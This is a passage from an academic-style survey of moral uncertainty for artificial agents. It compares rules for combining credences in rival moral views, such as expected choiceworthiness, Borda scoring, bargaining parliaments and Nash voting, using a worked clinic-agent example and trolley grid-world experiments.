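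Another group of ways around Lewis's theorem changes what the agent believes about value. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its *expected* goodness, and that this is consistent with decision theory. The agent has beliefs about how good each complete outcome would be and averages over them. Its desire for A no longer has to equal its credence in the single proposition "A is good". The clinic agent gets its score of −6.4 for asking the driver's permission this way, and Lewis's theorem does not apply to it. The drawback is that rival moral views must supply scores on a shared scale, not just verdicts of "good" or "bad".

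*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) rejects step 1, arguing that Jeffrey's own theory is inconsistent with the assumption that A's value stays the same when the agent learns A. In that theory, the value of a proposition is how welcome the news of its truth would be, and news that the agent already has has a value of 0. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, with a value of 10 if true and −10 if false, so that the average is 0. If the probability of A rises to 0.9 and the gap between the two values stays at 20, the values must become 2 and −18 to keep the average at 0. As the agent becomes certain of A, its value for A approaches 0. The paper also gives a separate counterexample to desire as belief with only two levels of goodness, so that version fails even without the assumption. Versions with many levels are consistent, provided that the content of "A is good" is not fixed.

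Hájek and Pettit make a similar proposal, in which the meaning of "A is good" depends partly on the agent's state of mind, just as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. When the agent's credences change, the proposition changes too, so it can continue to match the desire. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing would make the shifting proposition the claim that A is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that a reply can be easy and still succeed, and that several respectable theories of ethics do make goodness depend on the agent. The proposal creates a practical problem for an artificial agent. If the proposition behind a moral variable changed whenever the agent learned something, the clinic's staff could not compare Monday's reading of 0.6 with Tuesday's, or correct a reading with any confidence.

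### How moral confidence might change

An agent with moral credences needs some way to revise them. Testimony is the easiest source of evidence to program, and Abel and colleagues showed how an agent can learn from it in small problems with a reliable witness. The proof-of-concept versions of GRACE also learn from an advisor, but the advisor's corrections change a ranking of rules rather than a credence.

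Moral intuitions can be evidence in the same way if the agent has a view about how they arise. Suppose a breach of confidence strikes a nurse as wrong, and the clinic agent thinks this reaction has a probability of 0.5 if the welfare view is correct and 0.9 if the confidentiality view is. Its credence in the welfare view becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.36) = 0.45. If five nurses react this way and the agent treats their reactions as independent, its credence falls to about 0.07. If all five learned the reaction from the same lecturer, the agent effectively has one piece of evidence, and its credence should stay close to 0.45.

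Arguments are harder to account for, because they may contain no new observation. The rules of probability assume that an agent already sees everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could learn nothing from a valid argument whose premises it is certain of. In practice, a good argument against the doctrine of double effect might well raise an agent's credence that you ought to push the man from 0.225 to 0.4. A program that learns from arguments therefore needs an additional rule for what to do when it notices a consequence it had missed. Campolo's free agents have no credences in moral views, and the agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* have credences that stay fixed, so neither kind of agent has such a rule.

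A 2026 proposal for aligning very capable AI systems starts from the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes popularised as a method of inference. The idea is that an agent should never be more certain than its information justifies. Entropy measures how spread out a set of credences is:

H = −Σ p × log p, summed over the value systems.

The agent treats each piece of moral data as a constraint on its credences, then chooses the most spread-out credences (those with the highest entropy) that satisfy all the constraints. Suppose it is considering welfare, confidentiality and fairness views, and the data only fix its credence in the confidentiality view at 0.2. The data do not favour welfare over fairness, so it splits the remaining 0.8 equally between them. The resulting entropy is 1.52 bits, compared with 0.72 bits if it gave all 0.8 to welfare.

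When new data constrain the agent's credences, the agent changes them as little as the constraint allows. If it had credences of 0.5 in welfare, 0.3 in fairness and 0.2 in confidentiality, and new data required 0.4 for confidentiality, it would divide the remaining 0.6 between welfare and fairness in the old ratio of five to three, giving them 0.375 and 0.225. If the constraint makes some proposition certain, the method gives the same answer as ordinary updating.

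The aim is to prevent an AI from locking in one moral view too early. The AI would also maintain a fixed set of conditions, such as people's survival and their ability to keep thinking about ethics, and tolerate many value systems within those limits. Moral data could include people's preferences, signs of suffering, thought experiments and the history of moral change. The proposal deliberately leaves open what counts as moral data, so it does not explain how to turn a thought experiment into a constraint. The result would depend mostly on that step, as it did on the choice between 0.8 and 0.3 for the ethics committee.

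The starting point is also a problem, because the most spread-out credences depend on how the designer lists the options. If the designer lists one welfare view and one confidentiality view, each starts at ½. If the designer splits the welfare view into two versions, one counting total welfare and the other average welfare, each of the three options starts at ⅓, so welfare gets ⅔ altogether. The proposal suggests using the agent's current credences as the reference, which solves the problem for every later update but not for the first. The proposal is only theoretical so far, and its author describes it as highly speculative.

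## Whether an agent should act on its moral confidence

An agent could have reasonable moral credences and still have no reason to act on them. If we ignore its task, the clinic agent does best on average by asking the driver's permission. But several philosophers deny that moral credences affect what anyone ought to do. On their account, the agent ought to notify if the welfare view is correct and stay silent if the confidentiality view is correct, so asking is a mistake either way.

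### Factual risk and moral risk

The usual argument for acting on moral confidence compares two kinds of risk:

1. An agent ought to take account of the risk that its act will do harm.
2. The risk of doing wrong is relevantly similar to the risk of doing harm.
3. So an agent ought to take account of the risk that its act is wrong.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1. Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years, and a million-dollar device that could deflect it if we build it now. We should obviously build it, although there is a 99.9% chance of wasting the money. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the argument's conclusion but accepts this premise. In one of his cases, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, though it might contain arsenic. Using the bottle would be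 seriously wrong even if it turned out to contain sweetener.

Support for premise 2 comes mostly from examples. The Uehiro Centre blog post *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) applies the argument to eating meat. Someone may think that killing animals for food is probably permissible, but if it is wrong, it is nearly as bad as murder, and no comparable moral gain offsets that risk. MacAskill and colleagues give a simpler example. Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, and she thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter. Ordering the foie gras is worse on one view she takes seriously and better on none, so it seems inappropriate.

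Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, constructs a moral counterpart to Jackson's three drugs. A new ruler of the world is evenly divided between a view that values only pleasure and a view that values only human excellence. A spartan society would give each citizen 100 units of excellence and no pleasure. Life inside pleasure machines would give 100 units of pleasure and no excellence. A free society would give 95 of each. The free society is certain not to be the best option, yet nearly everyone would choose it and consider the choice reasonable. Tarsney concedes that readers already have strong opinions about such societies and may choose the free one because they like it.

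Weatherson attacks the simplest form of the argument, which relies on the rule that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is almost sure that eating steak is permissible and certain that eating tofu is. If she is also certain of the rule, she can deduce that eating steak is wrong, so she can't remain almost sure that it is permissible, and the rule makes ordinary moral doubt incoherent. Defenders can avoid this by concluding only that eating the steak is irrational, though perhaps not wrong. Weatherson replies that "irrational but in no way immoral" doesn't sound like the right verdict on Martha.

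The clinic agent couldn't use the simple rule anyway, because it has no option that is certainly permissible. Weatherson points out that legislators are usually in the same position, since a ban on meat might wrongly restrict people's liberty. An agent without a safe option has to consider how likely and how serious each possible wrong is.

Weatherson also offers a rival analogy, based on doubt about what is good for oneself. Bob has a colleague who thinks appreciating beauty is part of a good life even for people whom art leaves cold. Bob is one of those people and is fairly sure the colleague is wrong. He would lose almost nothing by visiting a gallery on his way home, but he doesn't bother, and Weatherson sees nothing irrational in that. Tarsney answers that the example relies on an implausible theory of the good life. Someone might more reasonably wonder whether happiness consists of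 pleasant moments or of satisfaction with one's life as a whole. It would make sense for that person to give up a little pleasure for experiences that will seem more satisfying in retrospect.

### Acting in line with one's own judgment

Another of Tarsney's arguments doesn't depend on the analogy. It starts from the enkratic principle, that rationality requires you to do what you justifiably believe you ought to do. Tarsney's example is Simon, who believes that fasting in the desert is the most worthwhile thing he could do, but also that endless parties would better satisfy his desires. If he goes to the parties, he can't justify the choice even to himself. Fasting fits his state of mind better, which suggests that rationality depends on beliefs about what is worth doing as well as on desires.

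The principle needs a qualification, which Tarsney takes from Ralph Wedgwood. Suppose you are 99.9% confident that an act will save one life, but there is a 0.1% chance that it will kill a million people. You believe the act would turn out best, but its expected effect is a loss of about 999 lives. Your remaining doubt can therefore matter more than your belief. Tarsney concludes that even a partial belief that you are morally required to do something gives you some reason to do it, and that the reason gets stronger as the belief does. This leaves open how to weigh such reasons against each other.

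In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden offers a different explanation of what goes wrong when people act against their moral beliefs. They are acting wrongly if the belief is true, and they ought not to hold it if it is false. Neither criticism needs a special rule about following one's beliefs. The disagreement with Tarsney therefore depends on whether a false belief about basic morality can ever be justified. Hedden finds it plausible that we can know the basic moral truths by reflection alone, in which case everyone's evidence supports them. But careful philosophers have, as Tarsney notes, reflected on these questions for centuries without agreeing, and it is hard to believe that only one group of them had any justification for its views.

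### Hedden's case against a further "ought"

In Hedden's subjective sense of "ought", what you ought to do depends on your factual beliefs and the true moral theory. In a further, *super-subjective* sense, if there is one, it also depends on your moral beliefs. Philosophers introduced the subjective sense for three reasons, and Hedden argues that none of them justifies the super-subjective one.

One reason to treat moral ignorance differently from factual ignorance is that anyone may be able, in principle, to discover basic moral truths by thinking. If you give a friend pills for a headache and they turn out to be rat poison, you may have had no way of knowing. A point in Risberg's *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* counts against this argument. Jill, the doctor in Jackson's case, could also discover which drug is the cure, by giving one of them to her patient and watching what happens.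 But she doesn't have that knowledge when she decides, so being able to acquire it doesn't help her.

Another reason for a super-subjective "ought" is that it could guide people who are unsure about morality. Hedden agrees that they want help, but thinks they already have ordinary reasons to keep thinking. Only a super-subjective "ought" would guide them in hedging, which means choosing an act that limits how wrong they might be. Hedden and Weatherson object that hedging requires a bad motive. Michael Smith had argued that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a "fetish". If Martha has concluded that killing cows for food is permissible but orders tofu in case she is wrong, Weatherson argues, she must be moved by a concern for rightness as such.

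Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues that hedging doesn't require this motive, that the motive isn't bad, and that an agent's motives don't settle which rule is correct. The first claim is convincing. Martha could avoid steak because she cares about the cow's suffering, even though she isn't sure that it matters morally. Tarsney adds, following James Dreier, that a good person may want to come to care about whatever matters, so someone who suspects that suffering matters will develop some direct concern for it. The motive also often looks admirable, as when someone returns an excessive tax refund "because it was the right thing to do". Weatherson has to say that such people misunderstand their own motives.

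The last reason concerns when ignorance excuses people. You aren't to blame for poisoning your friend if you had good reason to think that the pills were painkillers. Harman (2015) argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, anyone who did wrong while believing it right would be blameless, and such people are not blameless. Hedden reports Harman's example of protesters who shout at women outside abortion clinics. Assuming that abortion is permissible, the protesters are to blame for the distress they cause, even if some of them formed their beliefs responsibly. Hedden adds that moral ignorance could excuse people without there being any sense in which they ought to have acted as they did. For example, a brutal childhood may reduce someone's blame for an assault, but it doesn't mean that they ought, in any sense, to have committed it.

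This is a good objection to anyone who bases the super-subjective "ought" on blame. Tarsney doesn't, and claims only that moral beliefs affect what it is rational to do. Hedden calls the whole case tentative and allows that there may be other reasons to want such an "ought".

### The regress

An agent that is unsure about morality can also be unsure which rule to follow when acting under that uncertainty. It then seems to need a further rule for choosing between those rules, and another if it doubts that one, without end. If these rules are meant to guide action, an endless series of them looks useless.

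Sepielli replies that everyone who wants guidance has this problem. Someone who accepts only a rule for factual risk, like the one under which we should build the asteroid device, can doubt that rule too. Sepielli also expects that different rules will often converge on the same act, or at least exclude the same acts. The clinic agent, for example, will ask if it averages the moral scores or chooses the option with the least bad worst score, and will notify if it follows the more probable view. If it is unsure which of these three rules to use, it can still rule out silence. Sepielli admits that the rules may not converge, and that an agent might then have to act without guidance.

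Tarsney (2019) stops the regress by arguing that the enkratic principle binds agents whatever they believe about it, because following it is part of what it is to be a rational agent. Weatherson and Hedden think that the true moral principles have this kind of authority, but Tarsney gives it only to the enkratic principle.

Risberg thinks there is an earlier problem. Suppose an adviser tells Jill that she objectively ought to prescribe one drug and subjectively ought to prescribe another. She will want to know which "ought" to act on. Telling her that she objectively ought to follow the objective one and subjectively ought to follow the subjective one doesn't help. Picking one out by a plain fact, such as that people usually follow it, doesn't address her question. Picking one out as the one that is right to follow doesn't help either, because "right" has as many senses as "ought" does.

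Risberg argues that knowing what you ought to do, all things considered, would not settle what to do, though some philosophers hope it would. Suppose that, all things considered, you ought never to lie, even to prevent great suffering. You could know this and still wonder whether to lie. Since you already know every truth about what you ought to do, your question can't be about any of them. Risberg concludes that the question of what to do has no true answer, and that people answer it by forming an intention. You could even accept that it is irrational to keep wondering and still wonder, because that is one more claim about how people ought to think. If Risberg is right, Hedden and Tarsney may be disagreeing about real truths, but those truths could not settle what anyone is to do.

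### A sincere agent with abhorrent beliefs

An official might be 95% confident that persecuting a minority is right. Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, argues that people should live up to the correct principles, not to their own. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes the reason for conforming to one's principles when they are good: "because they are good, not because they are one's own." This view directly gives the right answer, that the official ought to stop regardless of that confidence.

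If the official instead averages over moral views, moral caution restrains him if he is half-hearted about persecution but not if he is a zealot. Suppose he gives a credence of 0.95 to persecution being a minor good, worth 1, and 0.05 to its being an atrocity, worth −1000. The average is 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, so he should stop. If he gives the 0.95 credence to its being a sacred duty, worth 1000, the average is 950 − 50 = 900, and he should continue.

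Defenders of moral confidence therefore restrict the kind of confidence that counts. Tarsney's principles cover only justified beliefs, and Sepielli's epistemic probabilities can differ from what anyone actually thinks. The official's 95% confidence is unlikely to meet either standard. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and they expect overconfidence in ethics too. But a review of Weatherson's book *Normative Externalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains a problem with the restriction. If the official should follow the principles he *thinks* his evidence supports, he may persecute people. If he should follow the principles it really supports, he may be unable to tell which they are. Defenders of moral confidence had made the same complaint about the rule "do the right thing".

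Huckleberry Finn is the reverse case. He believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but helps him out of friendship. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think he deserves full praise. Tarsney replies that we can hardly imagine Huck's belief being justified, so our admiration for him is poor evidence about people whose moral beliefs are justified. That is fair, but it also shows how heavily Tarsney's account depends on justification, since an agent that acts on moral confidence is only as good as the process that produced that confidence.

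### When somebody chooses the rule

Unlike Martha and the official, the clinic agent has a designer who chooses its rule. Asking which rule to install can give a different answer from asking what an agent ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion of right, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which an agent can use to choose. "Do what is actually right" may be the correct criterion, as Weatherson and Hedden believe, but no programmer can turn it into a procedure, because the program has to work from the quantities it stores and none of them is marked as the true moral view.

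A designer who agrees with Hedden could try to install the true view directly. Suppose a company supplies the agent to 100 clinics with similar cases, and each clinic's ethics committee picks one moral view to install. If 60 pick the welfare view and 40 pick the confidentiality view, 60 agents will notify and 40 will stay silent.

| Policy for the 100 clinics | Average score if the welfare view is correct | Average score if the confidentiality view is correct |
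|---|---|---|
| Each committee picks one view | −11 | −12 |
| Every agent asks permission | −8 | −4 |

Whichever view is correct, the company does better to install a rule that makes every agent ask. The same is true whenever between 20 and 80 of the committees would pick the welfare view. This argument uses only the true view, whichever that is, and a fact about how committees choose, so even someone who thinks moral credences are irrelevant can accept it. It does require an option, like asking, that isn't very bad on either view.

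Weatherson's objection about motives mostly disappears when the agent is a program. We might think less of Martha for caring about rightness as such, but a bus passenger has no reason to care about a program's motives if it acts well. A practical version of the worry remains, because if an agent pursues whatever it calculates to be right, one error about what is right can affect everything it does, while an agent built to protect passengers will go on protecting them. Harman's point about blame now applies to the designers, whose sincerity would not excuse them if they installed an abhorrent view, but it doesn't help them choose a rule.

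The regress can't stop the software from acting, because a program follows its top-level rule whatever credences it has. But the designers have to choose that rule, and they may be as unsure about it as anyone else. Risberg's view also still applies, because the designers could agree on every truth about what they ought to install and would still have to decide to install it.

The problem of abhorrent beliefs also remains, though designers can do more about it than the official's colleagues can. A designer who misjudges how a committee's rulings bear on the two views can produce an agent that becomes nearly certain of the wrong one. With the scores in the clinic case, an agent that averages will ask as long as its credence in the welfare view is between 0.25 and about 0.84. The designers could require it to consult the staff before acting on a credence outside that range, but it would then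 also have to stop and ask when its growing confidence was correct.

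## Combining confidence in rival moral views

The clinic agent asks the driver's permission because it averages its moral scores, but averaging is only one way to combine them. If an agent should act on its moral confidence at all, it needs a rule for choosing an action from its credences and each view's scores. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many such rules. Given the clinic agent's scores and its credences of 0.6 and 0.4, some rules make it ask the driver and others make it notify the employer.

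### Following the most credible view

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view with the highest credence. For the clinic agent that is the welfare view, so it notifies. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, explain that this rule is appealing because it never requires comparing one view's scores with another's and its instructions are consistent.

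They also give the usual objection that the rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that animal suffering doesn't matter and 0.2 that it matters as much as human suffering. Eating meat is worth 10 to them and harms the animal by 100. The more credible view permits the meal, and would still permit it if the harm were a million. Averaging the two views by credence gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 100) = −10, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining.

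The rule's choice also depends on how one counts the views. If the clinic's designers split the welfare view into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the confidentiality view becomes the favourite at 0.4 and the agent stays silent, even though it is still 0.6 confident that notifying is best. A variant, My Favourite Option, avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is notifying however one divides the welfare view. But it would never choose asking, even if asking were almost perfect on both views, because neither view ranks it first.

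### Averaging, and the problem of scale

Expected choiceworthiness is the average of an option's scores, weighted by credence:

EC(a) = Σ (credence in view i) × (score of a on view i), summed over all views.

- Silence: 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 0 = −12
- Asking: −6.4, as before
- Notifying: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−20) = −11

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. The agent weights each moral view's score for an option by its confidence in that view, then chooses the option with the highest total. They propose other rules for views that lack the numerical scores this requires. Even when a view does score the options, its unit and zero point may be arbitrary, as they are for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities.

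The agent's choice depends on the arbitrary unit used to score confidentiality. If we multiply every confidentiality score by a positive number k, the confidentiality view makes the same judgments as before, but the averages become −4.8 − 1.6k for asking, −3 − 8k for notifying and −12 for silence. Asking has the highest average only if k is between about 0.28 and 4.5. Below that range the agent notifies, and above it the agent stays silent. Neither view determines k, so the average of −6.4 for asking relies on the common scale stipulated in the case.

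One response is to use only the rankings. Borda scoring, a voting method, gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. On the welfare view, notifying gets 2 points, asking 1 and silence 0. On the confidentiality view, silence gets 2, asking 1 and notifying 0. Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.8 for silence, 1.0 for asking and 1.2 for notifying, so the agent notifies. Asking is close to the best option on both views, but the method treats it as halfway between best and worst.

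Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result of Borda scoring. Suppose the agent could telephone the driver's family, which scores −10 on both views. Each view ranks this third out of four, below asking. Asking now gets 2 points from each view, for a weighted total of 2.0, while notifying gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the agent asks instead of notifying.

A different response is to keep the scores but give every view the same spread. This means subtracting a view's average score from each of its scores, then dividing the results by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically are from their average. The welfare scores average −11 and have a standard deviation of about 6.5, while the confidentiality scores average −8 and have a standard deviation of 8.6.

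| Rule | Silence | Asking | Notifying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible view | −20 | −8 | −5 | Notify |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −12 | −6.4 | −11 | Ask |
| Borda scoring | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Notify |
| Equal variance | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | Ask |

Multiplying the confidentiality scores by k no longer matters, because it multiplies their standard deviation by k too. But scaling by the standard deviation also removes real differences in stakes. If the driver had already told half the town about the blackouts, the confidentiality scores might shrink to 0, −0.04 and −0.2. Scaling would enlarge them again, and the agent would treat a trivial breach of confidence like a serious one.

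### Domination by extreme views

Even on an agreed scale, averaging can let a view with very low credence determine the choice. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. The left room has four listed residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian view, which counts expected lives lost, scores entering the left room at −1 and the right at −2. A deontological view, on which the robot has a near-absolute duty to the person in plain danger, scores the left at −10,000 and the right at −1,000.

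The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian view and 0.01 in the deontological one. Its weighted average scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so it goes right. The clinic agent is just as vulnerable, because a third view with a credence of only 0.01 would make it stay silent if that view scored silence at 0, asking at −1,000 and notifying at −2,000.

Szabo and colleagues prove that no rule is more vulnerable to this problem than expected choiceworthiness, and suggest two replacements. The trimmed mean sets aside a fixed share of the credence at the top and bottom of each option's scores and averages the rest. Trimming 5% from each end removes the deontological scores, so the robot goes left. The highest median compares the options by their middle scores, weighted by credence, and Szabo and colleagues prove that it avoids domination entirely.

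In the clinic example, trimming 10% from each end changes little, and asking still scores best, at −6.5. Using the median changes more. When there are only two views, the median is always the score on the more credible one, so the agent notifies. The objection about stakes then applies again, because a 49% chance that an act is an atrocity would count for nothing. Szabo and colleagues mostly have in mind credences that represent shares of a population, and it does seem wrong for 1% of people to dictate to the rest. It is less clear that an individual should ignore a 1% chance of doing something terrible, since hardly anyone would ignore a 1% chance of causing a terrible accident.

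### Changing what the agent averages

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces the problems of scale and domination to one source, which is that the agent takes its numbers directly from the moral views. Makins would have it use its own desires instead. For each view T, the agent supposes that T is true and considers how much it would then want each option, all things considered. It maximises

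ED(a) = Σ d(a | T) × P(T), summed over all views,

where d(a | T) is the strength of that desire and P(T) is the agent's credence in T.

Makins describes a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view and 0.6 in a view that favours family. On the impartial view, a gift to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and a gift to relatives scores 10. On the other view, the scores are 40 and 60. Expected choiceworthiness is therefore 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. But suppose the winner's desires match these scores except that, if certain of the impartial view, the winner would want to give to the charity with a strength of only 30. The charity's total is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36, which is less than the relatives' 40, so the winner gives the money to the relatives.

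This allows the agent to include moral views that have no scores. The Ten Commandments forbid false witness but don't specify how bad it is, yet someone can still consider how much they would want to tell a friend a painful truth if lying were absolutely forbidden. The agent also doesn't need to convert units, because all the numbers measure one person's desires. Richard Bradley argues that we can't meaningfully compare desires across different suppositions. Makins replies that people do it all the time, for instance when they would like to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

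The main drawback is that this approach allows almost any desires. Makins accepts that a person can be perfectly rational even if they would hardly care about morality when certain of what it required, though we may criticise them morally. Extreme views also dominate again if moral judgments necessarily override every other motive, as Plato may have thought.

Artificial agents raise a further problem, because a program has no desires until somebody builds them in. Its designers would have to choose each d(a | T), and so would be choosing k by hand. These desires are also supposed to include everything the agent cares about. The clinic agent's task would therefore affect every number, and the staff could no longer read its moral assessment separately from its goal of keeping the clinic's work moving.

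In 2020, Jennifer Carr proposed avoiding the comparison by doing without moral theories. The agent instead divides its credence among narrower hypotheses about value and averages over them. In the clinic, one hypothesis might be that a breach of confidence is 5% as bad as a crash, and another that it is 15% as bad. If the agent gives each a credence of 0.5, it treats a breach as 10% as bad as a crash, without having to convert confidentiality units into welfare units.

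In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, Aboodi (2022) objects that the agent still has to justify the comparison, and that this problem is not specific to theories. Someone must explain why the candidates are 5% and 15% and not 50% and 150%. Aboodi nevertheless argues that Carr's method can be put into practice. The method is useful to designers because staff can argue about whether a breach is 5% as bad as a crash, whereas few people have any opinion about k.

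### Bargaining and parliaments

Nick Bostrom and others suggested treating moral views as delegates to a parliament, who reach decisions by bargaining and voting, as Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explain in the abstract of a 2023 paper on PhilArchive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a version based on the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Hänni and Popper give its formula. The agent chooses the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

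(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where uᵢ is the score on view i, pᵢ is the credence in that view, and dᵢ is the score on that view of whatever happens if the delegates fail to agree.

Suppose that if the clinic's delegates fail to agree, a lottery selects the welfare view with probability 0.6 and the confidentiality view with probability 0.4. This fallback scores 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−20) = −11 on the welfare view and 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 0 = −12 on the confidentiality view. Asking scores 3 points higher than the fallback on the welfare view and 8 points higher on the confidentiality view, while silence and notifying are each worse than the fallback on one of the views. No lottery gives a higher product than asking for certain, so the agent asks. Multiplying the confidentiality scores by k no longer changes the choice, because it multiplies every product by the same amount.

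However, the outcome depends heavily on the fallback. If the agent does nothing when the delegates disagree, the fallback is silence. Silence is the best result on the confidentiality view, so its delegate has no reason to agree to anything else, and the agent stays silent. A designer who replaces k with a fallback still makes a moral choice, though perhaps a less obvious one.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, propose to build such a parliament from language models. Each delegate represents one view and consists of three models:

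- A *generator* writes an answer to a moral question from the delegate's point of view.
- A *modifier* edits the other delegates' answers to make them more acceptable to its own view.
- An *evaluator* scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the view.

Every answer passes through all the other delegates' modifiers in turn. The evaluators then score the results, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Training rewards a modifier for fitting its own view, for raising the total score across all views, and for producing the winning answer. A modifier receives the reward for winning only if the answer fits its own view well enough, which is meant to stop delegates from becoming "people pleasers".

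The final vote uses expected choiceworthiness again, but limits each evaluator's scores to between 0 and 1. If each of the clinic's evaluators gave 1 to the best option on its view and 0 to the worst, asking would get 0.8 from both. The totals would be 0.4 for silence, 0.8 for asking and 0.6 for notifying. The limit prevents an extreme view from dominating, but like equal variance, it can give too much weight to a view on which little is at stake. The modifiers are more original because they can produce options that nobody listed. A clinic parliament might propose asking the driver's permission and offering an appointment the same afternoon.

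Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example answers that people had scored for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had the models score 20 new ones. The squared errors, summed over all 60 scores, were 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When the models gave each answer a single moral score without seeing the examples, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6, respectively.

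This comparison favours the parliament, because one number cannot match three different targets. For the answer that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, the human scores were 1, 0.1 and 0.8. The best single score, 0.63, would have a total squared error of about 0.45. The test shows that the models could imitate people's judgments of what each theory implies. It is still unknown whether the delegates would reach good compromises.

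### What consistency across decisions requires

Ouwerx and colleagues also warn that a parliament's choices can go round in a circle from one decision to the next, and Hänni and Popper show that bargaining has a related fault. They use a theorem about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, with moral views in place of the people. It has three assumptions:

1. Each moral view ranks gambles in a way that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
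2. The agent's own preferences meet the same conditions.
3. If every view ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the agent.

It follows that the agent's choices maximise a weighted sum of the views' scores,

U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …,

where none of the weights c₁, c₂ and so on is negative. The agent need not calculate this sum, but it must choose as if it did, and with the same weights every time.

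The theorem does not determine the weights. Expected choiceworthiness uses the credences as weights, and My Favourite Theory puts all the weight on one view, so both are consistent with it. In the clinic, the agent notifies if the welfare view has enough weight, stays silent if it has little, and asks if the weight is in between. Any one of these choices is therefore consistent with the theorem, and only a pattern of choices can violate it. For example, if an agent notified about one driver and stayed silent about another with identical scores and credences, no single set of weights would make both choices best.

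Nash bargaining fails this test. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two views and faces two decisions. The first decision offers either 1 unit on the first view and 0 on the second, or 0 and 1. The second offers either 2 units on the first view and 0 on the second, or 0 and 1. The fallback is always 0 on both views. If the delegates bargain over each decision separately, they settle on an even lottery both times. The expected total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 on the first view and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the second. But the agent could have followed the second view in the first decision and the first view in the second decision, for totals of 2 and 1. Bargaining over both decisions together would produce this outcome, but an agent rarely knows all its future decisions in advance.

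The same requirement counts against Borda scoring, because the weight each view gets changes with the list of options. Equal variance has the same problem if the agent rescales the scores for each new decision. The agent can avoid this by measuring each view's variance once, over many typical decisions, and keeping that scale.

Each of Harsanyi's assumptions is open to challenge. A view that forbids lying whatever the consequences does not meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because it implies that no amount of good can justify even a tiny probability of a lie. Someone who thinks each moral view deserves a fair chance may prefer tossing a coin to following either view, even when a weighted sum ranks all three options equally, and will therefore reject the second assumption. The third is easiest to accept when the views share the same factual beliefs, as in the clinic, where both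 use the agent's credence of 0.2 that the driver is ill. If each view came with its own estimate of the risk, both might favour the same act merely because at least one estimate was wrong.

### Trolley problems on a grid

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested two rules on learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They wanted each view's influence to depend on its credence and not on the units of its scores, which they called "proportional say". Their agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley heads for X people, and if the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. Under the utilitarian view every harm counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under the deontological view only harm the agent causes counts, so switching still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0.

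The first rule, Nash voting, gives each moral view a voter with a fixed budget. At every step, the voters spend part of their budgets on votes for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The voters learn by competing with each other. In the basic trolley problem, each one learned to spend its whole budget on its preferred action, so the view with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley threatened 2 people or 200. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and did not know how many people the second would threaten, the voters learned to save some of their budget if the first decision mattered little to them.

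In a second grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, compromise by switching it towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Switch towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian view | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological view | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose the switch, because the voter with slightly more credence could always outvote the other and had no reason to compromise. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voters without telling them which opponent they faced, the agent occasionally compromised.

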